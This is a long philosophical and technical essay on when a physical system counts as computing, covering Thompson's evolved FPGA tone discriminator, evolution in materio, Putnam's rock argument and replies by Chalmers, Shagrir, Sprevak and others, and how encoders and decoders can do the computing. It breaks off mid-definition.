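# When a physical system can be said to compute without a model of its physics

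## Devices that give right answers for unknown reasons

Mathematicians define computation abstractly. Addition, for example, is an operation on symbols, defined without reference to wires or voltages. Computers are physical objects, and the problem of physical computation, in both philosophy and computer science, is to say what relation must hold between an object and an operation for the object to count as performing it. For a laptop the answer seems easy, because engineers chose in advance which voltages would stand for 0 and which for 1, and they have a well-tested theory of why the transistors keep to that choice. But some devices give correct answers although nobody can say how their physics produces them. Most of the examples below came out of automated trial and error. These devices are a hard test for any account of physical computation because they lack a theory of how they work,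 which is part of what usually justifies calling something a computer.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

Adrian Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) reported the best-known case, an electronic circuit that no person designed. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small identical cells. Bits in an on-chip memory determine what each cell does and how it connects to its four neighbours. The experiment used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to distinguish square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz by holding its output at a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

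The task would be trivial with a clock or a few external timing components, but Thompson supplied neither. A single cell passes on a signal in a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to distinguish periods about five orders of magnitude longer.

A genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, varied only the 1,800 bits, starting from fifty random strings. The apparatus loaded each string onto the chip, played the chip five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the string by the difference between the chip's average output voltages for the two tones. Better-scoring strings had more offspring, which the algorithm made by recombining parents and flipping two or three bits in each string. The algorithm used no simulation of the chip, and no rule required the circuits to resemble an engineer's design.

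None of the first fifty circuits showed any ability at the task. After 220 generations, the best one was more or less copying its input to its output. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, though the waveforms were very strange. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. About half of the circuit had a wired path to the output. In a stricter test, he held as many cells as he could at a constant 0 or 1 without hurting performance. Thirty-two cells were necessary, and several of these had no wired path to the output. Holding one such cell constant badly degraded the circuit's performance, although the cell's own output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells acted through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic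 coupling, but did not establish either.

Further laboratory work explained much of the mechanism but not its core. The output changes only when the input wave falls, and its new value depends on how long the wave had just been high. Yet the main feedback loops settle into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high. For the rest of the pulse, which lasts half a millisecond at 1 kHz, the analysts could detect no activity in the chip, and its power consumption fell to the resting level. Within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, the output still reflected the pulse's length. The analysts could explain how the later stages turn a small difference in the first oscillations after the pulse into a steady output. They could also explain the unconnected cells, which sit beside signal paths whose delays are critical. They could not explain how the circuit retains the length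 of the pulse while it is inactive, but guessed that some stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour.

In Thompson's tests, the circuit worked perfectly across the 10 °C range that the population had experienced during evolution. Outside that range, at 23.5 °C and at 43 °C, the output flickered for a small fraction of the time on one of the two tones. Retellings tend to exaggerate the circuit's fragility. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field, describes it as working only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. The circuit did depend on the individual piece of silicon, however. When Thompson moved the final population to another region of the same chip, the circuit that had been the best lost about 7% of its fitness.

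### Evolution in materio

Julian Miller and Keith Downing concluded from Thompson's FPGA result that the same kind of search might exploit materials not made for computing. They called this approach evolution in materio. It uses an evolutionary search to find control signals that make an unmodelled material give desired outputs. The researcher picks a material that responds to outside signals and decides how to present inputs and score outputs, and the search sets the remaining signals.

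In 2004 Simon Harding and Miller reported a tone discriminator in liquid crystal, the device cited in the later debate. *Evolution in Materio*, by Harding, Miller and Rietman, describes the experiment. They removed an ordinary liquid crystal display from its controller and laid it on a board whose switches could join 64 contacts to eight external lines. One line carried the tone, one led to the recorder, one was ground, and five supplied constant voltages between −10 and +10 volts. An evolutionary search chose the wiring and the five voltages. The experimenters knew neither the display's internal structure nor its electrical characteristics. They wanted an output below 0.1 volts for a 100 Hz tone and above 0.1 volts for a 5 kHz tone, and they scored each configuration by the share of samples on the correct side. Some runs failed. The best-documented success had an unstable output that still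 differed clearly between the two tones. Successful configurations no longer worked when reloaded, but the behaviour returned after another two or three generations of evolution. The experimenters assumed that the display was behaving like a network of resistors and capacitors, but acknowledged that they had yet to prove that the liquid crystal was responsible for the result.

The method is attractive because an evolutionary search can find a working system even when people do not understand it well enough to design one, a point Harding and colleagues make in a shorter position paper. They found a discriminator easier to evolve in liquid crystal than in an FPGA. They later evolved a controller for a simulated robot, as well as logic gates that were slow and sometimes intermittent. They also cite a precursor from the 1950s, in which Gordon Pask grew iron wires in a dish of metal-salt solution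 until the wires responded differently to sounds of 50 Hz and 100 Hz.

Later work has widened the range of tasks. Mohid (2015), in *Evolution-In-Materio*, applied the method to function optimisation and classification. Jones (2023), in *Harnessing Evolution in-Materio as an Unconventional Computing Resource*, built a physical system that compresses images of handwritten digits, and it outperformed both a standard statistical technique and artificial neural networks built for the same purpose. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a successor to Thompson's experiment, a tone discriminator evolved on current hardware.

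### The vocabulary

An *abstract computation* is a mathematically defined operation, or sequence of operations, considered apart from any device. For both discriminators, it is the function that assigns 0 to "low tone" and 1 to "high tone". The *substrate* is the physical material or device said to compute, here a corner of a silicon chip or a liquid crystal display.

An *encoding* is the rule that turns an abstract input into a physical state of the substrate. Thompson encoded "low tone" as a half-second burst of a 1 kHz square wave. A *decoding*, or readout, turns a measured physical state into an abstract output. In the liquid crystal experiment, a reading above 0.1 volts meant "high tone". Experimenters need not settle the decoding before the device exists. Thompson's scoring rule ignored the sign of the voltage difference, so 5 volts could stand for either tone, and partway through the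 run the best circuit switched from one convention to the other without lowering its score.

A *physical model* explains how a device's parts and laws produce its behaviour. Thompson notes that designing a circuit like the evolved chip on paper would take coupled differential equations for every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon in it. Nobody has written those equations down. A *phenomenological model* describes which inputs give which outputs, based on observation, with little or no account of why. Thompson did produce a model of this kind, which shows that at the normal temperature the output is a steady 5 volts for frequencies of 4.5 kHz and above and a steady 0 volts at 1.6 kHz and below. Between those frequencies the output alternates, spending more of its time low as the frequency drops.

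A *finite-state automaton* is an abstract machine with finitely many states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. Two states are enough to describe the chip's response to pulses. A long pulse puts the chip in the state LOW and a short pulse puts it in the state HIGH, whichever state it was in before.

### Three questions, and two things a device might do

People arguing about such devices can easily confuse three questions: whether the device computes at all, which function or algorithm it computes, and what justifies saying so.

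Someone could be sure that Thompson's chip computes and still be wrong about which function it computes. In the experiment's tones, the high and low parts of each wave are equally long, so "is the frequency high?" and "are the high parts of the wave short?" always have the same answer. The scoring rule therefore could not favour one function over the other. On other inputs the answers can differ, and in those cases the chip's output depends on the length of the high part. It responds correctly to a single isolated pulse, which has no well-defined frequency, and it does not respond to the width of low-going pulses.

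Whether someone is entitled to claim that a device computes depends on their evidence. A device might compute without anyone being able to know it, and an engineer might have a long record of correct outputs that supports a false claim. In Thompson's case, the evidence includes the test results, the partial analysis of the mechanism, and the fact that a search selected the circuit for this task. Accounts of physical computation disagree about how strongly each supports the claim that the circuit computes.

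The phrase "function or algorithm" also covers two different achievements. Computing a function means giving the right output for each input. Broersma, Stepney and Wendin (2017), in *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices*, describe a computational problem in these terms, as a set of instances, each of which one can encode as an input and whose solution one can decode from an output. In symbols, let E be the encoding, H the physical change that the device undergoes, and D the decoding. The device gets the function f right if

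D(H(E(x))) = f(x)

for every input x in the intended range. The equation places no condition on what happens inside H.

Running an algorithm requires correct intermediate steps as well as correct outputs. One algorithm for telling the tones apart counts how often the wave rises in a fixed interval and compares the count with a threshold. Another measures how long a single high pulse lasts. A third looks up the answer in a stored list; for a yes-or-no question about inputs of n binary digits, a list of 2ⁿ entries covers every input. All three can give the same outputs, so a perfect score on the task is not enough to distinguish them.

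Attributing one of these algorithms to a device requires a further decoding that assigns abstract steps to the device's internal states at intermediate times. For Thompson's chip, the obvious candidate is the decoding its manufacturer intended, which treats every cell as a logic gate. Under that decoding, the configuration is an ordinary circuit diagram, which correctly predicts that the feedback loops freeze when the input goes high. But the diagram does not explain how information about the pulse's length persists through the freeze, and the circuit never performed the task in simulation. So there is good evidence that the chip computes a function, but the best available proposal about its algorithm fails at the crucial step. For the liquid crystal display, there is no proposal to test, only the suggestion about resistors and capacitors.

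### The puzzle

If success at the task is enough for computation, a device computes a function f whenever some encoding of its inputs and decoding of its outputs yield the values of f. By this standard, a plain wire can discriminate between tones. A 1 kHz tone fed into the wire comes out at 1 kHz, and a 10 kHz tone comes out at 10 kHz. If the decoding maps a 1 kHz output to "low tone" and a 10 kHz output to "high tone", the wire gives the right answer every time, even though whatever reads the output does all the discriminating.

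Something close to this happened in Thompson's laboratory. The instrument that averaged the output voltage was slightly sensitive to frequency. Without a correction, circuits that simply connected the input to the output received a small positive score for telling the tones apart, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson recalibrated the scoring so that such circuits would receive zero. This was plainly the right thing to do, but it can't be justified from the equation alone.

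Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014), in *When does a physical system compute?*, describe a bolder version of the same move, in which someone sets a stone or a soap bubble going, measures it at the beginning and the end, and only then picks a computation and a representation that connect the two measurements. A physical system can be represented in so many ways that almost any computation can be made to fit, which leads towards the claim that everything computes everything.

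The natural requirement, that a device counts as a computer only if its users know how its physics produces the answers, would exclude many devices that work. Thompson's chip would not be a computer, nor would the liquid crystal display, which Horsman and colleagues hold nobody can meaningfully compute with outside the tested range. Slime moulds, which researchers have used to find shortest paths without a firm grasp of the biology, would also be excluded. The requirement would not obviously exclude the wire, since the physics of wires is well understood. The chip's analysts already know how the later stages of its circuit work and lack only the effect that retains the length of the pulse. Oddly, if they identified that effect, the chip would become a computer without any physical change to it.

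## The argument that every object runs every program

The plain wire passed for a tone discriminator because the definition of success covered only inputs and outputs. An obvious repair is to also require that a device's physical states follow one another in the order that the computation prescribes. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that this requirement does not exclude even a rock, which seems to do nothing at all. According to Putnam, every ordinary object passes through the right sequence of states for every finite-state automaton.

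Putnam was arguing against the theory that thinking consists in running the right program. If rocks run that program too, the theory implies that rocks think. With Thompson's chip, the worry is simply that if every object runs every program, calling the chip a computer gives no information about it.

### The simple mapping account

Putnam's proof relies on the *simple mapping account*. On this view, a physical system performs a computation over a period of time if there is a mapping f from the system's physical states to the computation's states such that, whenever the system passes from physical state p to physical state q during that period, the rules of the computation take f(p) to f(q). The mapping f decodes the system's state at every step instead of only at the end.

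Some philosophers use "simple mapping" for a stricter condition. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* quotes a "simple mapping criterion" from Godfrey-Smith's *Triviality arguments against functionalism* (2009) that also requires the system to be disposed to make the right transition from states it never entered. Putnam's construction meets only the weaker version, which concerns the system's actual history.

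Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, explains that the account has attractions. It makes computation objective, because whether a suitable mapping exists does not depend on anyone's interests or judgement. It also lets many physical states map to one computational state, as any workable account must. In a laptop, a range of voltages represents a 1, and the same data may be stored in different parts of memory at different times. Physicists group different states in the same way. For example, countless arrangements of particles give a rock the same net charge.

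### Putnam's theorem

The proof, in an appendix to Putnam's *Representation and Reality*, concerns automata that have no inputs or outputs and run from state to state. It starts from the claim that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state at two different times, because gravity and electromagnetic radiation reach it from outside, some of them from sources that act as natural clocks. Putnam offered this as a fact about ordinary large objects that nothing shields from their surroundings, not as a law of nature.

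The other two premises concern what it takes to compute. One is that any collection of total physical states may count as one state type, however little its members have in common. The other is that an object runs a program if its physical states match the program's computational states over the object's actual history.

Let s1 be the set of all the total states that a rock is in during the minute after 12:00, s2 the set for the next minute, and so on up to s5, which ends at 12:05. Because no total state recurs, the five sets do not overlap. If we define A as "s1 or s3 or s5" and B as "s2 or s4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, just like an automaton that runs that sequence. If we instead define A as "s1 or s4", B as "s2 or s5" and C as s3, the rock is a three-state machine that goes through A, B, C, A, B in the same five minutes.

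| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 |
| Two-state automaton | A | B | A | B | A |
| Three-state automaton | A | B | C | A | B |

The recipe works for any automaton of this kind and any object that never repeats itself. Chalmers (1996) points out in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that A and B are each a fixed set of physical conditions, and that the clock times only pick out which conditions belong to each set. The meaning of A and B therefore does not change with the time of day.

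The mapping depends on the physical claim that the rock never repeats a total state. If one total state belonged to both s2 and s3, the rock in that state would be in A and B at once, and the mapping would fail. Chrisley (1995), in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*, doubts that Putnam can guarantee the claim except by distinguishing states according to when they occur, which would make them unsuitable as causes of one another. Chalmers does not contest the claim, because a theorem about every object that happens not to repeat a total state would be damaging enough.

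Others reached similar conclusions less formally. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, traces the idea to Ian Hinckfuss, who observed in the 1970s that a bucket of water standing in the sun has the functional organisation of a human being, given a suitable way of classifying its states. John Searle wrote in 1992 that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecular movement in the wall has the same structure as the program (quoted in Scheutz 1998, *Do Walls Compute After All?*). Searle concluded that which program an object runs depends on how an observer chooses to interpret it. A sceptic can fairly ask Searle to produce the pattern, and Sprevak notes that Putnam's recipe provides a way to do so. The recipe also works on objects much simpler than a wall.

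The theorem does not extend directly to automata with inputs and outputs, because we cannot match physical inputs to formal ones entirely at will. Putnam therefore made a narrower claim about such automata: any object with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton that has that behaviour. For unexplained devices, this claim is more threatening than the theorem. Thompson's chip has the right input-output behaviour, so if Putnam is correct, it counts the rises in the wave, times a single pulse and looks up the answer in a list, all at the same time. Computing a function would then be no different from running a particular algorithm.

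### Inputs and states that never occurred

The usual reply is that a system runs a program only if it would also have followed that program in other circumstances. An adding machine, for example, must be able to give the right answers to sums that nobody has put to it, as well as to those that people have. Chalmers finds that Putnam's rock fails to meet this standard in two ways.

Even the transitions the rock made are unreliable. Putnam grouped the states the rock passed through under the exact conditions of those five minutes. With one extra photon, or the Sun a centimetre further away (Sprevak's examples), the rock would have followed a slightly different path, and the grouping doesn't cover states off the original path. Putnam argued that being in A causes the rock to go into B. His reason was that an omniscient being could calculate the rock's evolution from its state and the conditions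 at its boundary. But the calculation also uses the boundary conditions at later times. Chalmers objects that this assumes what it should derive, since anyone who may stipulate what happens to the rock in the next minute can say what state it will then be in.

Putnam's grouping also matches the rock to only one run of the automaton, so the states that run never visits have no physical counterpart in the rock. Suppose the automaton's table contains A → B, B → A, C → D and D → E. A run that starts in A never reaches C, so the grouping assigns no physical states to C, and nothing about the rock makes it true that it would have gone to D if it had been in C.

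Chrisley considers Putnam's notion of causation too weak for computation. Putnam gives the example of a man named Smith, whose face twitches at the moment he drops a stone on a glass. If, under the given conditions, the twitch and the drop can only happen together or not at all, then anyone who sees the twitch can predict with certainty that the glass will break. Putnam took his notion of causal connection from mathematical physics, whose formalism does not distinguish the twitch from the drop. Chrisley gives the example of an animation of a Turing machine on a screen. The pictures follow one another in the right order, but no picture produces the next, so the screen only depicts a Turing machine. A computational description should also make it possible to predict what a system will do, which requires a fixed interpretation. Someone who revises the mapping as the rock changes can guarantee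 that the rock will be in state A tomorrow, but that guarantee gives no information about what the rock will be like.

Jack Copeland looked at how someone would construct the mapping. In the construction that Scheutz describes, one takes a real computer running WordStar, records the contents of its registers at every step, and pairs each entry with the state of some part of the wall at the corresponding time. The real computer does all the computing, and the wall's labels come from the record. Copeland proposed two necessary conditions for an honest labelling. It must not be drawn up after the fact, which abstraction/representation theory also rejects, and it must make the right statements true about what the machine would have done in other circumstances.

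Scheutz argues that a labelling can meet both conditions and still be absurd. He treats the physical conditions at an object's boundary as inputs and those inside it as states, then assigns labels interval by interval from the automaton's table, without copying a recorded run. He claims that this method makes every ordinary open system a model of every finite-state automaton.

### A clock and a dial

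Chalmers himself provides the strongest evidence that counterfactuals alone cannot stop the argument. He repaired Putnam's proof so that it survives his own objections. The repair needs an object with two parts: a *clock*, which reliably passes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, which has many possible states and stays in whichever one it is put in. These requirements are modest. Chalmers suggests patterns of radioactive decay for the clock and marks on a rock for the dial, and a wristwatch attached to the rock would also work.

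For example, an automaton might have four states, in which A and B alternate and so do C and D. Let [i, j] be the physical state in which the clock is at i and the dial at j. Successive clock readings map to A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and to C, D, C, D when it is at 2. If the dial stays at 1, the object never enters C. But if the object had been in C, it would have gone to D, because the dial would have stayed at 2 while the clock moved on. Every transition in the table therefore has a reliable physical counterpart, including those that never occur. A final clock reading would have no successor, so Chalmers assumes a clock that never runs out of new states.

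Chalmers attributes this result to how little structure an automaton without inputs has for an object to match. Such an automaton can only go through a fixed sequence of states and end in a cycle. Inputs add branches, because the next state then depends on both the current state and the input. A clock and a dial cannot match these branches because they behave the same way whatever the input.

But adding another simple part restores the result. An *input memory* is a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, as a tape recorder does. Two different input histories therefore never leave the object in the same physical state. This means we can work out which inputs led to each physical state, and map that state to the one the automaton would have reached after the same inputs. Chalmers proves that an object with a dial, an input memory and the right input-output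 behaviour implements every finite-state automaton with that behaviour. His example is a machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives. A second machine tests whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. If we add a recorder and a dial to the first machine, it is also testing for primes according to the definition. By the same reasoning, Thompson's chip with a recorder beside it would run every finite-state algorithm for telling the two tones apart.

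### Separate parts

Chalmers's remedy was to replace the ordinary finite-state automaton, whose states have no internal structure, with a *combinatorial state automaton*. Each state of this automaton is a list of components, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], and a table gives each component's next value in terms of the previous values of the components and the inputs. To implement one, an object must have a separate physical region for each component, and the regions must influence one another according to the table for every combination of values.

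This rules out the recorder. Suppose the next value of the first component of a three-component automaton depends on all three. Someone might try to imitate the automaton by putting an input memory in each of three regions. But the first region would then record only its own past, so changing the states of the other two would not affect what it does next, even where the automaton's table requires a different result.

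For this construction to work, every region must take in a full record of all the regions at every step, so the record triples in length each time. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, and the object would soon have to be larger than the known universe to hold it. Chalmers concludes that no physically possible object implements a complex combinatorial automaton by accident. He admits that an object built this way would still satisfy his definition. He does not supply the further condition needed to exclude it, which might be that a uniform causal mechanism underlies each transition.

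The reply based on combinatorial automata depends almost entirely on the requirement of separate regions, as Sprevak shows with arithmetic. Any list of whole numbers can be packed into a single number by using the entries as powers of successive primes, so [2, 1, 3] becomes 2² × 3¹ × 5³, or 1,500. A combinatorial automaton therefore differs from an ordinary one only in notation, unless its components correspond to physically distinct things. Sprevak argues that separate regions are neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

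The components of many real devices occupy the same space. Radio signals at different frequencies overlap, and the mercury delay lines of early computers stored data as pulses travelling through the same tube. Modern computers also move data around memory as they work. Chalmers had noticed this last case and suggested that a looser notion of independence might cover it.

Sprevak's argument that separate regions are not sufficient seems less secure. He divides an object into adjoining regions, applies Putnam's theorem to each, and treats events at the shared borders as the signals between them. This gives the right sequence of lists for the object's actual history. He says that extending the result to inputs and states that did not occur is not hard, but he does not write out the extension, and it would have to avoid the explosion in size that Chalmers calculated. For an unexplained device,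 the objection that separate regions are not necessary matters more. Unconnected cells influenced how Thompson's chip behaved, which suggests that its components, if it has any, may not match the cells on the manufacturer's diagram.

### Forms of the argument that survive

A definition of computation that requires real inputs and outputs rules out a bare bucket of water as a brain or a vending machine, so Godfrey-Smith added an interface to the bucket in an example that Schiller quotes. A simple Coke machine accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins and sells a can for 15 cents, so it needs three internal states to record whether it holds no money, 5 cents or 10 cents. When a coin is dropped into a bucket of water instead, it puts the water into a state it has never been in before and produces a unique pattern of ripples. A device fitted to the bucket sorts all the possible ripple patterns into "nothing",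 "a can" and "a can and 5 cents change". The bucket and device together sell Coke correctly, and the water's states can be grouped to match the machine's three states. The transitions hold for every sequence of coins within the period, including sequences that nobody inserts.

The obvious objection is that the decoding is too difficult, since the sorting device must already contain the answers. Schiller instead proposes restricting how states are grouped. Two physical states should count as the same computational state only if swapping one for the other would not change the machine's later behaviour. A real vending machine passes this test because it behaves the same whether its 10 cents came from two small coins or one large one. The bucket fails because water disturbed by two coins later ripples differently from water disturbed by one, so after a swap the sorting device would need new rules.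 The test works only if the sorting device may not be adjusted.

Shagrir describes an electronic gate with two inputs that can be said to compute either AND or OR, depending on which voltages count as 1. A voltage is low if it is under 2.5 volts, middle if it is between 2.5 and 5, and high if it is above 5. The gate gives a high output when both inputs are high, a low output when both are low, and a middle output otherwise. If 1 means "above 5 volts", the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If 1 means "above 2.5 volts", the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. Both descriptions are reliable, hold for every input, and use the same physical quantity throughout, without strange groupings or an elaborate interface.

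Larger circuits can be ambiguous in the same way. Shagrir describes a second type of gate that computes AND under either reading of the voltages. A chain that alternates the two types performs four ANDs in a row under one reading and AND, OR, AND, OR under the other. Each reading applies the same convention to the whole chain. Shagrir argues that an object can therefore satisfy all of Chalmers's conditions for two equally complex computations at once. He does not claim that such a circuit computes everything, and he accepts that very few objects implement any given complex automaton. Chalmers accepts this multiplicity and sees no harm in it, because whether any particular description fits is still an objective question.

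One can also accept the simple mapping account in full and deny that it does any damage. The absurd conclusion that a bucket of water thinks follows only with a further premise, that whatever runs the right program thereby has a mind. Without that premise, it is harmless to say that the bucket runs every program, because the bucket shows no intelligent behaviour to explain. A stone also maps to a circuit diagram, and nobody thinks this threatens electrical engineering. An engineer modelling a Coke machine considers only mappings whose inputs are coins, whose outputs are cans, and whose intermediate states lie on the causal path between them. These restrictions come from the purpose of the explanation, not from the definition of computing. Chrisley rejects universal realisation but agrees that computation could still explain things if universal realisation were true.

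On this liberal position, Thompson's chip computes, and so does the bench under it. But people wanted to know whether a computational description of the chip explains or predicts anything that a similar description of the bench does not. To find out, they would have to check whether the states lie on the causal path and whether the description holds for new inputs, which is much the same as what Chalmers requires. The disagreement is largely over whether these checks decide if a device computes or only if it is useful to say so.

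### Information and noise

Two recent proposals keep the mapping but add physical constraints. Anderson and Piccinini, in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), call theirs the robust mapping account. Its key condition, physical-computational equivalence, requires that as a system evolves, its physical states carry exactly as much information about the evolving computation as the computational states they map to.

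The condition appears to exclude the tape recorder. A machine that tests one number after another discards each number after testing it, but the recorder keeps them all. The physical state of the idle machine with its recorder therefore carries more information about the course of the supposed computation than the matching computational state does. Putnam's rock fails the condition for the same reason, because knowing that it is in s3 also reveals how far the run has progressed, whereas knowing only that it is in A does not. But the condition works only if something other than the computation determines what counts as a physical state. If "s1 or s3 or s5" may itself count as a physical state of the rock, it carries exactly as much information as A.

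Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, starts from dynamics. Let F be the physical change that takes a system from one moment to the next, G the corresponding step of the abstract computation, and Π the rule that groups physical states into abstract ones. The system implements G only if

Π ∘ F = G ∘ Π

over some stated range of physical states. In words, letting the system change and then reading off the abstract state must give the same result as reading off the abstract state first and then applying the abstract rule. It follows that two physical states in the same group must always move on to the same group.

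Real devices are noisy, so Dehghani adds two demands. The groups must lie further apart than twice the uncertainty ε in the physical state, so that a small disturbance cannot turn one symbol into another. And the right transition must be very probable. If the abstract rule takes state i to state g(i), and Bᵢ is the group of physical states that realises i, then

K(x, B_g(i)) ≥ 1 − δ

for every physical state x within ε of Bᵢ. Here K is the probability that the system moves from x into the group that realises g(i), and δ is a tolerated rate of failure.

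Putnam's rock fails Dehghani's conditions because its physical state changes continuously. Its state just before 12:01, which belongs to A, is arbitrarily close to its state just after, which belongs to B, so no gap separates the two symbols. The clock and dial can meet the conditions if the clock has well-separated ticks and the dial has firm stops, since the groups are then distinct and the transitions reliable. The two formulas still allow tick 1 to be grouped with tick 3. Dehghani's conditions therefore rule out matches that hold by accident, but not odd groupings of sturdy states. They also leave Shagrir's gate with both of its functions, provided that its voltages stay clear of the thresholds.

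Dehghani also distinguishes computing from computing autonomously. For the latter, some physical state inside the system must select what the system does next:

xₙ₊₁ = F_C(yₙ)(xₙ)

Dehghani requires that a system's internal readout pick its next operation, and calls this requirement closure. The test case is a droplet bouncing on a vibrating bath of liquid. Each bounce leaves a slowly fading wave, and the waves steer the droplet, so the bath holds a memory of the droplet's path. In an experiment by Perrard, Fort and Couder, shifting the timing of the bounce by half a cycle made the droplet retrace its path and cancel the waves as it went. The system therefore writes, stores, reads and erases information. But it lacks closure, because the experimenters imposed the shift from outside. They also did not demonstrate a set of separated states with a table of transitions. A detector that triggered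 the shift whenever the waves grew too strong would give the system closure.

Closure concerns independence and not power. Dehghani points out that a controller that does nothing but flip between two operations satisfies it.

### What an unexplained device would have to show

Some of these conditions concern what the experimenters did. For example, the laboratory notebook is the place to check whether anyone drew up the labelling after the fact. Harding and Miller fixed their decoding before the search began. Thompson's output convention was settled only during the run, but it stayed the same afterwards while he tested the chip on new inputs. This is the kind of prediction under a fixed interpretation that Chrisley wants.

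An outside tester can check how a system responds to inputs that have not occurred by supplying them, as Thompson did. Reliability under disturbance can be tested similarly, and his temperature tests give a rough idea of the range over which a condition like Dehghani's might hold. Unvisited internal states are harder to test, because an outside tester can reach them only through some sequence of inputs. This is easy in the two-state description of the chip, where a single pulse can reach either state. But Dehghani's formula applies to the full physical state, so it requires that all the internal conditions behind a steady 5 volts lead to the same response to the next pulse, and tests can only sample those conditions.

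Comparing inputs and outputs cannot establish a device's component structure, because devices with different parts can produce the same output for every input. To show that a device has the parts an algorithm calls for, and that they interact as the algorithm prescribes, someone has to fix or alter one part inside the device and observe the others. Thompson began to do this by clamping cells, but the analysts never found the part that stores the length of the pulse. Nobody has reported a comparable experiment on the liquid crystal, and it is not clear what its parts would be.

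## When the encoding does the computing

A real computer supplied the labels for Searle's wall, and whatever read the plain wire's output distinguished the tones. Neither the wall nor the wire did any of the computing. More often, a device does part of the computing and the encoding or decoding does the rest, and it takes some care to work out how much each contributes. A device with two inputs is small enough to do this by hand.

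### An adder that passes for an XOR gate

Exclusive-or (XOR) takes two binary digits and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose the substrate is a circuit whose output voltage is the sum of its two input voltages. If 0 volts encodes 0 and 1 volt encodes 1, the four possible inputs produce outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 2 volts, whereas XOR requires 0, 1, 1 and 0.

| Inputs | Sum (volts) | 1 if above 0.5 | 1 if above 1.5 | 1 if between 0.5 and 1.5 |
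|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Function | | OR | AND | XOR |

A decoder with a single threshold cannot give XOR, because its output changes only once as the sum rises and XOR has to change twice. Choosing other voltages does not help. Let a₀ and a₁ be the voltages that encode the first digit, and b₀ and b₁ those that encode the second. For XOR, the sums a₀ + b₀ and a₁ + b₁ must lie on one side of the threshold, and a₀ + b₁ and a₁ + b₀ on the other. But both pairs of sums have the same total, and two numbers above a threshold cannot have the same total as two numbers below it.

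The rule "output 1 if the sum lies between 0.5 and 1.5 volts" does give XOR. The circuit is the same as before, so the decoder must have supplied the missing step of treating the smallest and largest sums alike.

The adder still contributes something. Of the sixteen functions of two binary digits, a decoder can obtain only eight from the three possible sums, namely those that give the same output when the inputs are swapped. It cannot recover the first digit, for example, because 0, 1 and 1, 0 give the same sum. If two plain wires, one for each digit, replaced the adder, a decoder could obtain all sixteen functions but would have to do all the computing.

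The encoder can instead work out the XOR of the two digits, set the adder's first input to 0 or 1 volt to represent the answer, and hold the second input at 0. The adder then outputs the answer unchanged, and a single threshold at 0.5 volts reads it correctly. The device only has to hold its state until someone reads it, which a switch left in one position could do equally well. The equation D(H(E(x))) = f(x) holds for both arrangements, with the same adder as H.

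### Conditions on the encoder and decoder

Information theorists faced this problem when they studied how reliably noisy parts can compute. *On the Capacity of Noisy Computations* (Simon, 2016) reports that early work imposed two conditions to keep the encoder and decoder from doing any of the computation. The encoder had to treat each operand separately, and the decoding had to be one-to-one. Applied to the adder, separate encoding rules out the precomputed XOR, because whatever sets the first voltage has no access to the second digit. One-to-one decoding rules out the band between 0.5 and 1.5 volts, which gives the same answer for 0 volts and 2 volts. It also rules out AND and OR, because a single threshold gives the same answer for two of the three sums.

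Under these conditions, no code can make a noisy AND reliable without the ratio of data digits to physical digits falling towards zero as the blocks of data get longer. Later researchers got positive results by encoding the operands jointly. But Simon observes that in those models it is as if the encoder had already worked out the result and the noisy device merely transmitted it.

A milder condition is that the encoder must send different inputs to different states. *On the Capacity of Noisy Computations* (2011), an earlier version of Simon's paper, explains why this might be enough. It counts a process as true computation only if the process loses information, as XOR does in reducing four possible inputs to two outputs, and treats anything else as communication. An encoder that keeps all inputs distinct cannot fully carry out such a computation.

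An encoding can compute the answer even when it gives every input pair a different code. Applying the rule that turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ XOR x₂, x₂) twice restores the original pair, so no two inputs share a code, but the first digit of the new pair is already the answer. Suppose that digit is represented by 0 or 10 volts and the second by 0 or 1 volt. For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the adder then outputs 0, 11, 10 and 1 volts, and a threshold at 5 volts gives XOR. The adder and threshold only have to discard the second digit.

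### Emulation, and what it leaves open

Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, faced the same difficulty in saying what an arbitrary physical system computes. They focus mainly on systems such as cells and brains, where no designer chose a decoding in advance, so investigators have to infer or impose one. They admit that these systems can't be sharply distinguished from built computers. Their borderline case is a natural turbulent flow that someone modifies to carry out a chosen computation, which is close to what evolution in materio does.

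In their definition, a physical system has a set of states and a rule f, where f(t, t′, x) is the state at time t′ of a system that was in state x at time t. The abstract machine has its own states and its own rule g. An encoding function φ assigns to each abstract state y a set φ(y) of physical states. The physical system *emulates* the machine if

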